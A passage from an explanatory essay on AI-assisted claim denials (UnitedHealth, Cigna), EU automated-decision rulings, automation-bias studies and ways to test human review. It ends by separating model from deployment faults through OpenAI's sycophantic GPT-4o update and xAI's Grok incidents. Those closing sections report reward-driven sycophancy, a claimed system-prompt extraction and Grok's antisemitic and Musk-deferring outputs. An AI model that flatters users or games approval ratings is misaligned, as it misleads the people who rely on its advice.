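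No court has yet decided whose account is right. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company got an extra month to produce the documents ordered in March. On 1 September, Elkins let the company add a defense based on the "filed rate" doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a business has filed with a regulator, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. On 4 September, the company filed its new answer, again denying that the tool replaced physicians. The court had not certified a class by then. A May schedule set the trial-ready date at about 6 December 2027, but at least some of its deadlines have since moved.

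### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The plaintiffs allege that over 90% of UnitedHealth's claim denials are reversed on appeal, which news reports and social media posts have turned into an AI with a "90% error rate". UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and says that part of it appears to rest on data about the whole Medicare Advantage market. No court has found the figure to be true.

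Even if the 90% figure is true, it covers only the refusals that patients appealed, so it isn't the error rate for all refusals. According to Potter, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If that means 200 appeals for every 100,000 refusals, 180 of those appeals would succeed. Assuming that every successful appeal corrects an error and every failed one confirms a correct refusal, 180 refusals were wrong, 20 were right, and nobody has checked the other 99,800. The share of wrong refusals could then be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

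People who appeal tend to have strong cases, or relatives with the time and confidence to argue, so they are not a random sample of the people refused. The reversal rate on appeal can therefore be much higher than the share of all refusals that are wrong. The invented insurer sends out 1,900 refusals, of which 300, or 16%, are wrong. Thirty of the wrongly refused customers appeal and win. If three of the rightly refused customers also appeal, and all three lose, the reversal rate is 30 out of 33, or 91%.

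An insurer may also reverse a decision for reasons other than an error in the original. The patient may have sent in new records, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim wasn't worth fighting. And an appeal tests the final refusal, including any changes staff made, so we can learn little about the tool alone from the result.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to look further, especially when more people appeal. Potter reports that across the market in 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests. Members appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That is over 300,000 reversals, or nearly one in ten denials. To estimate how many of the rest were wrong, an independent reviewer would have to recheck a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

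### Cigna and the doctor who pushes the button

In *Lokken*, the insurer says its doctors decide without the tool. Cigna, another large US insurer, made a different defense in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a California lawsuit over a system called PxDx. Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret that term, and that it complied because its doctors were the ones using the system.

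Judge Dale Drozd rejected this on 31 March 2025. Courthouse News reported that he wrote that Cigna read the plan as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this conflicted with the plan's plain language. Cigna's reading was an abuse of discretion, so the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, which requires a benefit plan's administrator to act in its members' interests.

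Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to coverage, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge to Plan Administrators Use*. He allowed them to amend those claims. Much as in Minnesota, the claim about who made the decision went forward, but the claim that the patients should have been paid did not, at least for now.

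The ruling addresses the plaintiffs' allegations and does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd also dismissed the fiduciary claim for three of the six plaintiffs. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label may matter for publicity, but the plan required a medical director to make the decision, and a list of billing codes could replace a doctor's judgment as completely as a neural network could.

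The best-known evidence in the case concerns speed. According to the benefits consultancy NFP, the news organization ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and that PxDx denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. At that rate, doctors spent about 100 hours on all the denials combined. One plaintiff first learned from ProPublica's article that Cigna was using PxDx. Under an April 2026 schedule, the plaintiffs had until 15 October to ask the court to certify a class, and Cigna has until 23 December to oppose it.

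### When a score counts as the decision in Europe

In the American cases, the question arises because an insurer promised a human decision, but in the European Union it can arise without any promise. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. To stay outside the rule, a company has to argue that a person took part in the decision.

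Uber made that argument in Amsterdam, where drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious behavior, but that specialists in Krakow investigated and two of them had to agree before it dismissed anyone. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the specialists had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision.

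Uber lost because it could not prove that requiring two reviewers to agree was a strong safeguard, though it may have been one. The plaintiffs in Lokken are in a harder position because in a US contract case they have to prove the breach, so the discovery order matters a great deal to them.

The same court ruled that day on Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. Ola automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings. It also gave drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile that affected the rides they were offered. The judges treated both the deductions and the profiling as automated decisions.

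The EU Court of Justice dealt with scores more generally in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, the company outlined its method but kept secret how it weighted the different factors. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

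The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Luxembourg court was also worried that people would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could then decline to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

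The judgment means a company can be the decision-maker without ever dealing with the customer. A developer that sends an insurer a score for each claim could fall under Article 22 if the insurer's staff nearly always follow it. But the court set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that staff rely on the score. The invented insurer's adjusters accept 1,900 of 2,000 recommended refusals, or 95%. Since 1,600 of the 2,000 are right, adjusters who assessed each claim independently would also agree most of the time.

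### Evidence of who decided

The filings and judgments suggest collecting six kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead on its own: how long reviewers spent on each case, how often they overrode the tool, what information they saw, what authority they had to disagree, any targets they worked under, and outcomes before and after the organization adopted the tool.

The simplest check is time per case. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the invented insurer's 2,000 recommended refusals need 500 hours of adjusters' time a year. If timesheets show 60 hours, the insurer is probably breaking its promise that an adjuster reviews every refusal. But an average can hide large differences between cases. A doctor might approve 95 simple cases in bulk and spend half an hour on each of five difficult ones. Logs usually record how long a file was open, so they overstate review time if the reviewer leaves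 a file open during lunch. A short review may also be adequate because someone else did the work earlier, such as a nurse who prepared the file, or because the check is quick, such as spotting that a customer has submitted the same bill twice.

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. A rate close to zero could mean that the model is good or that the reviewers are idle. The adjusters in the invented example reverse 100 of 2,000 recommendations, or 5%, which might look healthy to someone who didn't know that 400 were wrong. An investigator can check by having an independent adjuster review a random sample of the refusals that went out. In a sample of 190, about 30 should be wrong. If the tool had been wrong only 5% of the time and the adjusters had caught those errors, almost none would be. A high override rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, because reviewers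 may be overturning correct outputs.

The measured rate of departures from the tool also depends on which stage of review the investigator counts. In UnitedHealth's process, when a coordinator approves a stay longer than the tool forecast, no physician sees the file. A rate based only on the medical directors' cases would miss these departures and make it look as if staff followed the tool more often than they did.

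Next, the investigator should reconstruct what was on the reviewer's screen. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and a button can hardly do more than approve the recommendation. For the invented insurer, this means checking whether adjusters could open the medical certificate and the policy wording, and whether they did. Access logs may show that no one opened the documents, even though they were all available, as software vendors like to point out. The score can also influence a reviewer who never saw it, through a coordinator's summary or the timing of a referral. Even a reviewer with all the right information can miss errors for psychological reasons, which the investigator should test for separately.

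Employees often have more authority to disagree with an automated decision on paper than in practice. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that the person overseeing a decision needs both the authority and the competence to change it. The best evidence of that authority is whether managers reversed employees who disagreed, whether those employees had to write a justification that agreeing would have spared them, and how they fared at their next evaluation. The incentive and disciplinary records in Lokken could therefore be more informative than the official policies. An empty disciplinary file may mean either that staff were free to disagree or that none of them dared to.

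Even if a manual grants employees discretion, targets can take it away in practice. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If a court finds this accurate, the target would be hard to reconcile with using the tool only for planning. But stays that match the forecast don't prove that anyone was following it, because a good forecast would match them anyway, at least on average. It is more useful to look at cases where the treating doctor recommended a much longer stay than the tool projected. It also matters who had to meet the target, because a target for coordinators might affect which cases they refer and when, but leave the medical directors free to decide as they like.

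Comparing outcomes before and after a tool was introduced can't isolate the tool's effect if other things changed at the same time. Elkins ordered documents going back to 2017 partly to allow this comparison. She cited a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth says it did not use the tool before naviHealth took over this work in July 2019, so the new contractor and the new tool arrived together. A stricter contractor could have raised the denial rate without an algorithm, and the pandemic changed both hospitals and nursing homes soon afterwards.

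UnitedHealth's own account makes two better comparisons possible. naviHealth also manages stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where it says it does not use nH Predict. If refusals rose in nursing facilities but stayed flat in those hospitals, that would suggest the tool was responsible, while a rise everywhere would suggest that naviHealth's general approach was. Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for policy documents about the hospitals because the tool was not used there, but its absence is why the hospitals would be a useful comparison group. The second comparison uses a change in May 2023, when, according to UnitedHealth, coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization but kept using it for patients already in a facility. If the tool had been driving refusals, they should then have fallen in prior authorization relative to those for patients already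 in a facility. The best months to check are those before January 2024, because new federal rules on Medicare Advantage coverage decisions began to apply then.

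## Test whether the human check could catch errors

An adjuster can open a file, spend 15 minutes on it and still approve a wrong refusal. The insurer would have kept its promise of a review, but the review wouldn't have helped the customer. Human review of an automated system only helps if people check its outputs effectively and consistently. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that they don't always do so. An investigator therefore needs to find out how many errors the reviewers could realistically have caught.

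### How reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of using other available evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a paper on pathologists, describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person adopts wrong advice without checking it properly. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumor that the software left unmarked. The invented insurer's 300 wrong refusals are all errors of commission, because the tool recommended each one and an adjuster accepted it.

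Researchers first studied complacency, a related problem, in aviation. A complacent pilot doesn't check an automated system often enough to notice when it fails, usually because other tasks need attention. Automation bias, by contrast, affects a particular decision on which the system has given advice. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. They concluded that both affect experts as well as beginners, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

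If they are right about attention, access logs have a further weakness as evidence. A log may show that the adjuster opened the medical certificate, but she may have looked only until she found something that fit the refusal she had already seen recommended.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system but was in fact simulated. The suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave them reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, or between two and three of the 12, while the most experienced rated 45.5% correctly.

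These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, points out that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The most experienced group had only five radiologists (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). The study also compared only correct and wrong advice, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without advice. And some of the errors may not have been deference, because a radiologist could have rejected the suggested category and still chosen another wrong one.

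Two other experiments address some of these doubts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI, which provides the missing baseline. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a correct or deliberately wrong estimate of the cancer risk. The table shows how much experience protected people in all three experiments.

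| Task and measure | Readers | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly | Inexperienced | 79.7% (correct advice) | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% (correct advice) | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% (correct advice) | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable | Inexperienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% (no AI) | 46.7% |
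| | Very experienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 63.3% |
| Correct next step for breast cases | Early-stage residents | 77.3% (correct advice) | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% (correct advice) | 89.3% |

Experience helped every time, but it protected the mammogram readers much less than the others. One reason may be that some errors were more obvious than others. The wrong risk estimates shown to the residents differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and an advanced resident reading about a plainly suspicious lump has good reason to disbelieve a low estimate. The advanced residents did notice, since their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 when it was correct to 1 when it was wrong. The early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

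At an insurer, "a trained adjuster" could describe people who catch errors at very different rates. An adjuster with 15 years' experience of medical claims may notice errors that a new employee who has just finished a two-week course would miss.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that investigators should also look at what a system didn't flag, because reviewers may search less carefully there.

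Language models give advice in fluent prose rather than as a category or a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

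Those averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the second group also got about 90.5% of those right, it was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The physicians therefore rejected or worked around the wrong advice most of the time, although the errors clearly made their answers worse. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

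### Why the measured rates differ so much

Rosbach and her colleagues report a much smaller effect than the mammography experiment did. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they did half of the images under a time limit. Overall, the AI improved their performance. In about 7% of cases, though, an expert dropped an initially correct judgment in favor of an inaccurate AI estimate. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%.

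The 7% pathology rate and the mammography results count different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show that pathologists are more careful than radiologists. The pathology rate counts only judgments that went from right to wrong, which leaves out images the expert would have misjudged anyway. The mammography figure counts every wrong rating that followed wrong advice, whatever its cause. The pathology rate better measures the harm the advice did, but the mammography figure is closer to what a patient cares about, which is whether anyone caught the error.

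Time limits did not make these reversals more common in the pathology experiment, but they made them worse by leaving the experts' final estimates further from the truth. An insurer that tells its adjusters to work faster might see bigger mistakes even if the tool influences the same number of their decisions.

People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The correct figures were in tables on the same screen. Participants corrected 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of those where the figure was for the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted.

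That 31% may have little to do with deference. In one difficult table, the AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing how companies report emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly, so most rejected good advice. An insurance adjuster who doesn't understand a policy exclusion is in a similar position, and telling her to be more skeptical of the tool won't help.

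Some evidence also comes from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs. They caught the error in the other three-quarters, the reverse of the invented insurer's record.

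### Evidence that people do not simply defer

Some recent trials have looked for automation bias and not found it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients at two Chinese hospitals and sent a report, including preliminary diagnoses, to the specialist about to see them. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. An algorithm did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of specialists who had received a report from the notes of those who hadn't.

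This is good evidence that specialists weren't copying the reports into their notes, but weak evidence about whether they would catch errors, because nobody planted any in the reports. When a report was right, a specialist who followed it blindly would often write the same diagnosis as one who ignored it.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined how doctors respond to wrong advice. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on screen and some without. When the suggestions were hidden, the assistant still produced them in the background, so the researchers could see how often the doctors made the same mistake on their own. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of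 the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. That 17-percentage-point difference could have arisen by chance (P = .09). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Overall, the assistant made the doctors more accurate.

The 38.8% is the study's most useful number for an investigator, who would otherwise read 55.8% as the rate at which doctors deferred to a wrong AI. More than two-thirds of that agreement may have had nothing to do with the AI, because doctors and software both tend to get hard cases wrong. Doctors also defer to human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

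People also reject advice they should take. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations, for instance because they have seen the system make mistakes. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either possibility.

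Where the AI is consistently better than people, a human check could make decisions worse. According to an essay in JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, this could happen in some parts of medicine within a few years. The argument doesn't help the invented insurer much, because its adjusters reverse no correct refusals, so their review catches 100 errors and adds none. In other cases, an investigator should count both the correct outputs that reviewers overturned and the wrong ones they missed.

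### What helps reviewers, and what does not

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) accordingly recommends supervision in which trainee doctors state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's advice.

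This won't eliminate the problem. The pathologists had made their own estimates first, and the AI's estimate still influenced their final answers almost as much as their own did. The two-week gap may have weakened the safeguard, since few people would remember a percentage for that long. An insurer could have the adjuster record "pay" or "refuse" and then show her the recommendation immediately. Even if she changes her mind too easily, the insurer would have a record of both answers and could see how often she abandoned a correct one after seeing the recommendation.

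Making advice easier to check should also help. Liu and her colleagues report that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. The emissions experiment fits this, since participants caught most of the errors they could find by looking at the table. Sánchez suggests that easy checking may explain why AI has done well in breast screening. In a large Swedish trial, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked area on a scan, whereas checking a diagnosis written by a language model takes almost as much work as making one. This explanation is plausible but untested. A claims tool could make checking easier by showing the relevant line of the medical certificate beside the policy clause it supposedly fails to satisfy.

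Employers can also change how much work it takes to disagree with an AI. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to mark it wrong. Participants who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. An insurer that measured only overall accuracy might therefore keep the requirement. This would hurt customers whose claims the tool wrongly refused, because they depend on an adjuster being willing to reverse its decision.

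Accountability can help, depending on what people have to answer for. In an experiment with simulated flight tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But an adjuster who has to answer for the number of files she closes each day has a reason to agree with the tool. Dratsch also recommends making radiologists feel accountable, according to RSNA, but his experiment did not test this. Paying people may not have the same effect. In the emissions experiment, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no difference, though it was small and most participants had little chance of winning it.

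Explanations are a less reliable safeguard, although software vendors often offer them. Liu and her colleagues found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the research described by Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it. An adjuster who reads "refused because the illness began before the policy" may take it as a finding and not check the date. An insurer that relies on such explanations should be able to show that its adjusters catch more errors with them than without.

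### Measuring the catch rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers identify and reverse before they take effect. For the invented insurer, the number of wrong refusals that reach customers is

wrong recommendations × (1 − catch rate).

The tool makes 400 wrong recommendations a year. If the adjusters caught 80% of them, 400 × 0.20 = 80 wrong refusals would reach customers. They catch 25%, so 400 × 0.75 = 300 do. The tool makes the same number of errors in both cases, so all 220 additional wrong refusals are due to the weaker human check.

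An investigator looking into past harm can use old files to estimate the share of wrong refusals that adjusters caught. The independent recheck of a sample suggested that about 300 of the refusals sent out were wrong. The adjusters had already reversed 100 others, so they caught 100 of about 400. This estimate covers the past year but does little to explain why the adjusters missed so many.

To learn that, the insurer can seed the adjusters' queue with known errors, much as the experimenters did. It takes old claims that independent experts agree were valid, changes the names, and attaches a recommendation to refuse. It then adds these files to the ordinary ones and blocks any letters for them from going out. The adjusters may know about the test, but not which files are part of it. Knowing about it could make them more careful, so they may perform somewhat better than usual.

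The insurer should also seed refusals known to be correct, because an adjuster who reversed every refusal would catch every seeded error. One in five of the tool's recommended refusals is wrong, so the insurer could mix 100 seeded errors with 400 correct refusals. This would keep the tool's apparent error rate the same, so that a sudden run of errors doesn't put the adjusters on guard.

Suppose the adjusters catch 25 of the 100 seeded errors. Allowing for chance, their true catch rate is probably between 17% and 34%, so about 265 to 330 wrong refusals reach customers each year. If they caught five of only 20 seeded errors, the rate could be anywhere from 11% to 47%, and the insurer would have learned very little.

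The seeded errors must also resemble the real ones. Suppose the tool makes 400 errors, of which 100 are misread dates and 300 are misapplied policy exclusions. Adjusters catch 70 of the misread dates and 30 of the misapplied exclusions, or 25% of all the errors. If the insurer seeds equal numbers of each, it will measure a catch rate of 40% and conclude that 240 wrong refusals reach customers, when the true number is 300. Misread dates are easier to invent, so an insurer could seed too many of them without meaning to.

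The insurer can use the logs to help determine why errors were missed. If nobody opened 30 of the 100 seeded files, the adjusters caught 25 of the 70 errors in the files they opened, or about 36%. The 30 unopened files are evidence that the insurer broke its promise, and the 45 errors missed in opened files are evidence that the review was ineffective. The insurer should also record any case in which an adjuster spotted the error but a supervisor restored the refusal, because better training for adjusters would not have changed that outcome.

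Finally, the test needs an unaided baseline like the one in the Spanish consultations. The insurer gives the same 100 valid claims, without the recommendation, to a randomly chosen group of its adjusters. Suppose they wrongly refuse 30. Adjusters who saw the recommendation wrongly refused 75, so the recommendation accounts for 45 of those mistakes. At that rate, it accounts for 180 of the 300 wrong refusals among the year's 400 errors. The adjusters would probably have made the other 120 on their own. Changing the screen would not prevent those, but better training or a clearer policy might.

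### The reviewer's fault or the designer's?

An adjuster who misses an obvious error has failed at her job. The certificate was in the file, she had the authority to reverse the refusal, and some of her colleagues would have noticed the error. The advanced residents show that trained people can resist bad advice. In the emissions experiment, participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, which suggests that attitude matters too. If every lapse were the designer's fault, reviewers would have less reason to be careful.

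The reviewer may also be legally liable. Sánchez notes that a clinician can face liability both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. He cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article says clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with a reason other than that the system produced it. The same advice applies to an adjuster. If she can write only "tool recommends refusal" in the file, she has not checked the recommendation. She can follow the advice by writing a reason such as "treatment began before the policy start date, see certificate".

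The first argument for blaming the designer is that these lapses are predictable. Someone at the insurer chose to show adjusters the recommendation first, and decided how many files they would review in a day and whether reversing a refusal would take one click or a page of justification. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is typically unintentional, and that frictionless interfaces and organizations that treat AI as authoritative both encourage it. An employer that knows this and still counts on constant vigilance does so with little support from the experiments. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, has criticized government oversight policies on similar grounds. Blaming the adjuster alone can turn her into what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

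Reviewers can be at fault for missing errors even when the misses were predictable, just as speeding drivers are at fault even though road engineers can predict that some will speed. It matters more whether a competent person in the adjuster's position would have caught the error, which can be tested by seeding files with known errors. If nearly every adjuster catches between 20 and 30 of 100 seeded errors, the likely cause is the conditions they share, for which the insurer is responsible. If most catch 60 and one catches five with the same files and the same time, there is enough evidence to ask that adjuster to account for the misses.

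Comparing adjusters with each other can still mislead, because a whole team may have picked up the same bad habit. The insurer can check by having a random half of the adjusters decide before they see the recommendation, with the full 15 minutes for each file. If their catch rate rises from 25% to 65%, a better process would have prevented about 160 of the 300 wrong refusals, and most of the blame for those belongs to whoever set up the process. If it stays at 25%, the insurer may have hired people who can't do the work, or people who can but don't bother, and only in the second case is it mainly the adjusters' fault.

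## Separate faults in the model from faults in its deployment

The investigator knows that the hypothetical insurer's tool makes 400 wrong recommendations a year and that the adjusters let 300 of them through. The investigator does not yet know how many of those 300 errors a better tool would have prevented, or how many a better-run claims department would have caught. This affects who can fix the problem, because the developer can retrain the tool, but only the insurer can give its adjusters more time.

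### Four tests

An investigator can use four tests to separate the two kinds of fault, although none of them is reliable alone.

In the better-model test, the investigator asks whether the harm would still have happened with a better model in the same deployment. If not, the model was a but-for cause. The better model should be one the developer could have supplied, such as an earlier version or the same model after a repair the developer has since made. A model that never made mistakes would prevent nearly all harm, so an investigator who used one for comparison would almost always blame the actual model. The test can also overestimate how many customers a better model would protect, because adjusters who see fewer errors may check less carefully.

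In the better-deployment test, the investigator keeps the model and imagines that the organization had released, used and checked it properly. This test can go wrong in a similar way, because never switching the model on would have prevented all the harm. A fair comparison is with a deployment that still gets the work done, at a cost the organization could have borne. Hindsight is also a problem, because a missing safeguard looks obvious once its absence has cost someone money.

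For the specification test, the investigator compares the model's behavior with the developer's written account of how it should behave. A departure points to a fault in the model, though it doesn't show whether the fault is an alignment failure or a capability error. But the specification may be missing, vague or bad. If the claims tool's specification read "refuse any claim with an incomplete form", the tool could meet it while turning away honest customers who had left a box blank.

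The disclosure test has two parts: whether the developer knew of the weakness and warned the deployer, and whether the deployer used the model for something the developer intended. If the developer warned that the tool can't read handwriting and the insurer used it on handwritten certificates anyway, that is mainly a deployment failure. Likewise, UnitedHealth says nH Predict is for planning discharges, so staff who used it to refuse care would have gone beyond its stated purpose. But the test favors developers who don't look for problems, because a developer that never tried its tool on handwriting has nothing to disclose. It also favors a developer that hides the important warning among two hundred others in a manual.

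### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, tending to please people at the expense of good advice. It flattered users, but also fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

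OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

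OpenAI in effect ran the better-model test when it restored the previous version. The product and its users stayed the same but the answers became more balanced, so the new model was a but-for cause. The model also failed the specification test, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

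Better evidence of an alignment failure comes from the night before the rollback, when OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) to reduce much of the harm quickly. If that worked, the model must have already been capable of less flattering answers, since only its instructions had changed.

The original prompt may have been part of the problem. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback, and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as a remedy, so the two versions would have differed even if the old one had not contributed to the flattery.

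By the better-deployment test, the deployment was also at fault. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Its other test results looked good, so it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". If it had listened to the testers and held the update back, the same model would have flattered only them and the small group of users in the trial.

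OpenAI disclosed the update poorly. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that the release notes gave too little information. It also couldn't blame users for asking ChatGPT for personal advice, which was an ordinary use of a general chatbot, though OpenAI wrote that this use had not been a primary focus.

People at OpenAI made one mistake in training, which produced the alignment failure, and another in releasing the model. The two were connected because OpenAI's small-scale trials before a launch look at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win users' approval would do well in such a trial. An investigator who treated the training and the trial as independent would overestimate how much protection the trial offered.

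### xAI's explanations for Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. People at xAI had to explain Grok's behavior several times in 2025, and they didn't always blame the same thing.

| When | What happened | Explanation from xAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok 3 blocked sources that called Musk or Donald Trump top spreaders of misinformation | An employee changed the system prompt |
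| May | Grok posted about "white genocide" in South Africa | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt |
| 7–8 July | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies | A code update brought back old instructions |
| Mid-July | Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own | The model's reasoning led it to do so |

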